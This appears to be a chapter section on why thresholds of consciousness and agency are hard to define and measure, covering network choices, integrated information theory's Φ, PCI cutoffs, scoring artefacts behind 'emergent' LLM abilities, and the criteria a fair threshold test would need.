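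The tests directly measure something closer to agency than to feeling, since an animal that revises its goals when food makes it ill is adjusting its behaviour to circumstances. Showing that it also feels takes separate evidence, and the best of that comes from people. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire taught volunteers to blink at a tone that came before a puff of air to the eye. Only people who had noticed the connection learned to blink when there was a gap between the tone and the puff, but people learned whether or not they had noticed it when there was no gap. Other psychologists have disputed this pattern, but if it holds, at least one part of unlimited associative learning goes together with awareness in humans. It is harder to test whether the same is true of bees, because they can't report what they notice.

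## Why the threshold is hard to define and measure

To look for a threshold in a brain, a colony or a country, a researcher first has to describe it as a network. That takes at least five decisions: what counts as a node, what counts as an edge, how long a time step lasts, where the system ends and which statistic to calculate. Changing any one of these decisions can move the same system from one side of a threshold to the other.

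### What counts as a node

The United States is almost certainly one large connected network if the nodes are people and the edges are conversations, but it is more than 300 million separate networks if the nodes are neurons and the edges are synapses, because synapses don't run from one person to another.

Grouping nodes together can have just as large an effect. A random network of 10,000 nodes with a mean degree of 0.5 has about 2,500 edges and no giant component. If we sort the nodes at random into 100 groups of 100, without adding any edges, we can count two groups as connected when at least one edge runs between their members. There are 4,950 pairs of groups, with an average of about half an edge per pair, so roughly 39% of pairs are connected. The groups therefore have a mean degree of about 39, far above the threshold of 1.

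In brain research, the equipment often determines what counts as a node. Del Ferraro and colleagues used cubes of rat brain about a millimetre across as nodes, each containing roughly 10,000 neurons by their estimate. They kept only every fourth point in each slice of the scan, because the usual image smoothing makes neighbouring points correlate. This sampling was sensible, and the cubes roughly matched the volume of tissue the researchers could silence, but neither fact shows that a cubic millimetre is the right unit for integration.

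Under integrated information theory (IIT), the right units are those that give the highest system φ, and Albantakis and colleagues allow them to be anything from brain regions down to quarks. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) work out that a group of small units can count as one larger unit only if the group is more integrated than anything inside it. In one example, each small unit has a system φ of 0.024 by itself. Two of them joined by a very weak connection have only 0.005 together, so they remain two units. If the connection is much stronger, the pair qualifies as a possible single unit.

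This is principled but very hard to apply. One also has to decide which states of the parts count as the larger unit being "on". There are 14 ways to do this for two parts over one time step, 65,534 for four parts, and about 10^77 for four parts over two steps.

### What counts as an edge

Functional connectivity comes as a number, and researchers usually choose how high it must be to count as an edge. Suppose a scan of five brain regions gives these correlations:

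| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| B | | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| C | | | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| D | | | | 0.58 |

The network then depends on the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Edges | Mean degree | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 4.0 | all five regions together |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.0 | all five regions together |
| 0.40 | 4 | 1.6 | A, B and C; D and E |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.4 | A and B; three isolated regions |

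The same scan gives a connected brain network at a cutoff of 0.30 and a network in two pieces at 0.40. The cutoff also changes which regions are critical to keeping the network connected. At 0.30, removing C or D splits the network, but at 0.10 removing any single region leaves the rest connected.

A cutoff can also make a gradual change look sudden. If an anaesthetic slowly weakened all ten correlations by the same percentage, the network would split in two after a fall of about 3% with a cutoff of 0.35, or about 17% with a cutoff of 0.30. Either split would look like an abrupt loss of integration.

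### Cutoffs that assume a threshold

Two of the brain studies that used percolation theory chose their cutoffs by looking for the giant component. Del Ferraro and colleagues started with a penalty on connections severe enough to disconnect the rats' brain areas, then relaxed it until one cluster included the hippocampus, the nucleus accumbens and the prefrontal cortex. Arese Lucini and colleagues lowered a correlation cutoff and watched for the jumps at which separate clusters merged. They required edges within the merging clusters to pass the cutoff just before the jump, and edges between those clusters to pass the slightly lower cutoff just after it.

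Both teams had good reason to want sparse networks that were still connected, since they were asking which nodes mattered most, and neither claimed to have measured a threshold for consciousness. But their networks can't be used as evidence for one, because the procedure would bring any network, even one built from noise, close to breaking into disconnected pieces. With long recordings of 1,000 unrelated signals, for example, a giant component would appear after one had added roughly the strongest 500 of the 499,500 correlations.

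The rat experiments independently test the nodes that Del Ferraro's team picked, but not the cutoff. To locate a threshold this way, researchers would have to fix the cutoff in one group of people and then apply it unchanged to others as they lost consciousness.

### Time steps and boundaries

The time step matters partly because a slow recording can hide which way signals travel. To estimate the direction of each link, Del Ferraro and colleagues tested whether activity in one cube helped to predict activity in another cube at the next scan, two seconds later. A signal that takes 20 milliseconds each way could make 50 round trips in that time. They also left a link undirected if prediction worked in both directions or in neither. This was harmless for their purpose, but anyone looking for reentry, the two-way exchange of signals, would need to tell those cases apart.

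How connected a system is also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Nine people who all report to a chair and never speak to one another form a connected network if the chair is included, but are nine isolated nodes if she is left out. The boundary is also part of the dispute about split-brain patients. If one hemisphere passes hints to the other by moving the face, the two are connected in a system that includes the face, but a map of the brain alone would not show that connection.

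In IIT, the correct boundary and units are the ones that give the highest system φ. This leaves the researcher no discretion, but it requires a calculation that nobody can do for a brain.

### Which statistic to calculate

Even if researchers agreed on all of this, they would still have to choose a measure of integrated information. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified the possible measures by how they divide the system, which probability distributions they compare and how they compare them. His scheme has 5 × 12 × 7 = 420 combinations. Requiring a few attractive properties reduced these to a handful, but researchers still have to agree on the properties.

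The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures on simulated networks of eight nodes. No two measures agreed consistently, and only some seemed to capture a combination of integration and variety. Because the measures can disagree even on networks this small, a peak or threshold in one of them is weak evidence of a peak or threshold in the brain.

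Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, object to calling such measures approximations of Φ. An approximation has some limit on its error, whereas a proxy is a practical measure that may rise and fall with the quantity of interest. They compare these measures to GDP, which is used as a proxy for a country's standard of living. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is a proxy in this sense. It works well in people, but nobody can calculate the Φ it is supposed to stand for.

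### Whether Φ has a value at all

The deeper objection is that Phi may have no well-defined value to approximate for most physical systems. Barrett and Mediano (2019) gave three reasons for this in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, which addressed version 3.0 of integrated information theory.

One objection to integrated information theory (IIT) is that its axioms don't determine how to measure the distance between states. If one unit changes by 3 and another by 4, the total change is 7, the straight-line distance is 5 and the largest single change is 4. If one unit changes by 5 and the other stays the same, all three measures give 5. The first change can therefore be larger than the second, equal to it or smaller, depending on the measure. IIT 4.0 uses a different comparison, so this objection mainly affects the older version.

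The other two still apply to IIT 4.0, according to Barrett and colleagues. The calculation starts by treating every state of the system as equally likely. That is easy for switches, but a neuron's voltage varies continuously and has no exact limits. Equal probabilities can't be spread over an unlimited range. Dividing the voltage into steps makes the calculation possible, but researchers then have to choose the size of the steps and show that the answer doesn't grow without limit as the steps get smaller.

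The last problem is that Φ requires the probability of the next state given only the present one, which can be undefined when a system has memory. Barrett and Mediano imagine a counter that goes up or down by 1 at random, and a unit that is "on" when the count is above, say, 10. If the count is 11, the unit has a one-half chance of staying on at the next step, but if the count is 12 or more, it will certainly stay on. Knowing only that the unit is on, we can't tell which is true, and because the counter has no limits, we can't calculate the probability by treating all counts as equally likely. At the scales researchers usually study, brain activity also depends on more than its present state. Since IIT requires a comparison of every possible choice of units and time steps, Barrett and Mediano argue that a single choice with an undefined probability is enough to leave Φ undefined.

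Marshall and colleagues offer a partial answer by assuming that, at the finest level, the world consists of two-state units whose next state depends only on the present one. A larger unit's state can depend on a sequence of earlier states, and its probabilities are derived from the small units that make it up. The unlimited counter could not exist in a finite world of this kind. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields, not two-state units. The answer therefore defends Φ only if physics has a suitable finest level, which nobody has shown.

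### Many values for the same system

Φ can be ambiguous even for a very small system. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (Hanson and Walker, 2023) examines two logic gates that feed each other. One switches on if both its inputs are on, and the other if at least one is. IIT 3.0 requires identifying the part of the system that best counts as the cause of each gate's state, but several parts tie, and Φ depends on which one the researcher picks. In a simplified calculation, one choice gives 5/36 and another gives 5/72.

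The full calculation has 83 possible answers for this pair, including zero. A three-unit model of the yeast cell cycle has 244, ranging from 0 to 0.83, and the published value was 0.09. Of the ten published systems that Hanson and Walker checked, only a pair of units that copy each other had a single value, and three had both zero and positive values. Having both is particularly awkward because IIT's only threshold for consciousness is the line between zero and more than zero.

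Several people have proposed ways to break the ties. Choosing the largest of the tied parts gave a single positive value for all ten systems, but it failed for three gates that each output the majority value of their inputs. IIT 4.0 has its own rules for ties, so Hanson and Walker's counts don't apply to it. Their argument that ties get worse in larger systems is weak, because their formula undercounts the possible probability distributions. With four states and probabilities in steps of a quarter, it gives at most 16 distributions, but there are 35.

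### The cost of the calculation

Even after someone has chosen the units, the time needed to compute Φ grows faster than exponentially with their number. There are about 116,000 ways to divide 10 units into parts and about 52 trillion ways to divide 20. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz analysed a network of 282 neurons from the worm *C. elegans* in 1998. There are about 4 × 10^84 ways to divide those neurons into just two parts, and IIT requires a similar search for every candidate system inside the worm. Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has computed Φ for a realistic model of any physical system.

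Defenders of Φ can reply that a quantity may exist even if nobody can calculate it, and Barrett and Mediano accept this. The planets, for example, had positions whether or not astronomers could calculate them. But astronomers could check their approximate predictions by looking at the sky, whereas there is no separate way to observe Φ.

Even if researchers could compute Φ, they might not learn much about sentience from it. Barrett and colleagues think it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures. On their reading of IIT, a huge idle grid of logic gates would have a very high Φ but experience only empty space. They also doubt that the theory can account for the capacity to suffer.

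### No fixed points outside humans

The cutoff for PCI is based on people's reports of whether they were conscious, which an octopus can't give. Researchers could stimulate some of an octopus's neurons, which number about 500 million and are mostly in its arms, and measure how complex the response was. But a score of 0.25 would mean very little, because it would depend on the electrodes, pulse strength and recording length, which would all have to differ from those used in humans. To find the right cutoff for octopuses, researchers would already need to know when an octopus is conscious.

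It is even less clear how to run the test on an ant colony, where the "pulse" could be a drop of sugar, a puff of alarm scent or the removal of fifty ants. With a program, a researcher could record either the chips' voltages or the numbers the program calculates, and the two might give very different scores.

Temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury freezes at −39°C, so a mercury thermometer can't measure anything colder. Physicists extended the scale with other instruments that agreed with mercury where both worked. Researchers could try the same thing with consciousness, moving from adults who can describe their experiences to monkeys trained to signal what they see, and then to animals with similar brains. At each step, two signs of experience would have to agree in the same animals. Researchers could study some other species this way, but the evidence would weaken as the animals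 became less like us. For ant colonies and programs, there is no accepted sign of experience to start from.

Agency is easier to measure than sentience because researchers can block a system's path to a goal and see whether it finds another. They still have to decide how quickly and how often it must succeed to count as an agent.

### Thresholds created by scoring rules

A sharp onset can also come from the way researchers score a test. AI researchers have argued about this since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a typical graph, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then their scores climb quickly.

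In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such jumps could be a mirage. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right in a row, and larger models are steadily better at each digit:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If only a perfect answer earns a point, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the models themselves did not change abruptly. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer's team also deliberately produced similar jumps in networks that process images.

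The survey disputes that this explains every case, and its counterexamples include modular arithmetic and French–English translation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that continuous scores can mislead too, such as the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes. On questions with four options, a model that always bets everything on the first option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option an equal chance gets a better score of 0.75, even though neither has learned anything about the questions. A later version of that work, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concludes that abilities appear once a model's average error in predicting text falls past a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when continuous scores are used. The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes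 the suddenness as contested.

Studies of anaesthesia face the same problem. To squeeze a hand on request, a person has to hear the words, understand them, remember them and move. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, she will squeeze about 66% of the time. At 70% per step this falls to 24%, and at 50% to 6%. Her responses could therefore drop sharply over a small range of doses while every underlying ability, and perhaps her experience, faded gradually.

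Averaging across people can make a sudden change look gradual. If twenty people each lost consciousness in an instant, but at different doses, the average curve would slope gently. To learn the shape of the transition, researchers need to follow individuals and try more than one scoring rule.

### What a fair test would require

A convincing test for a threshold would have to meet five conditions:

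1. The researchers choose the nodes, edges, time step, boundary and statistic before they collect the data, and say where they expect the threshold to be.
2. They vary the coupling itself in small steps, in both directions, and change as little else as possible.
3. They repeat the experiment with systems of different sizes. A genuine phase transition should get sharper as the system grows. In random networks, for example, eight times as many nodes should halve the width of the blurred region.
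4. Several measures that rest on different assumptions put the change in the same place.
5. A separate sign of experience or goal pursuit, one that plays no part in calculating the measures, changes there too.

Researchers can already meet the first four conditions in simulations and come close with living neurons in a dish. In 2006, Ilan Breskin, Jordi Soriano, Elisha Moses and Tsvi Tlusty gradually blocked the synapses in cultures of rat neurons and watched the giant component break up. But researchers don't agree on what would count as a sign of experience in a dish of neurons.

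Researchers could now run a full test for a threshold in agency using groups of AI agents. They could give groups of 100 and 800 agents the same instructions, vary how many others each agent can message, and then block the group's usual way of reaching its target. If the change from failing to recovering happened over a narrower range of connections per agent in the larger groups, and several measures of integration changed at the same point, that would be good evidence for a threshold.

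For sentience, human volunteers are the best subjects available. Researchers could set a cutoff using one group, then give a second group an anaesthetic in small steps and wake people at different doses to ask what they had experienced. That would meet the first condition, most of the fourth, and the fifth except for experiences people forget. The second is harder to meet because anaesthetics also change arousal and memory. The third cannot be met because nobody can make a person's brain eight times larger, and adding electrodes would enlarge only the recording.

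The fifth condition is the main obstacle with an octopus, although better behavioural tests could help. Behaviour may never be enough with machines, because the unfolding argument shows that two networks with very different wiring can behave the same way.
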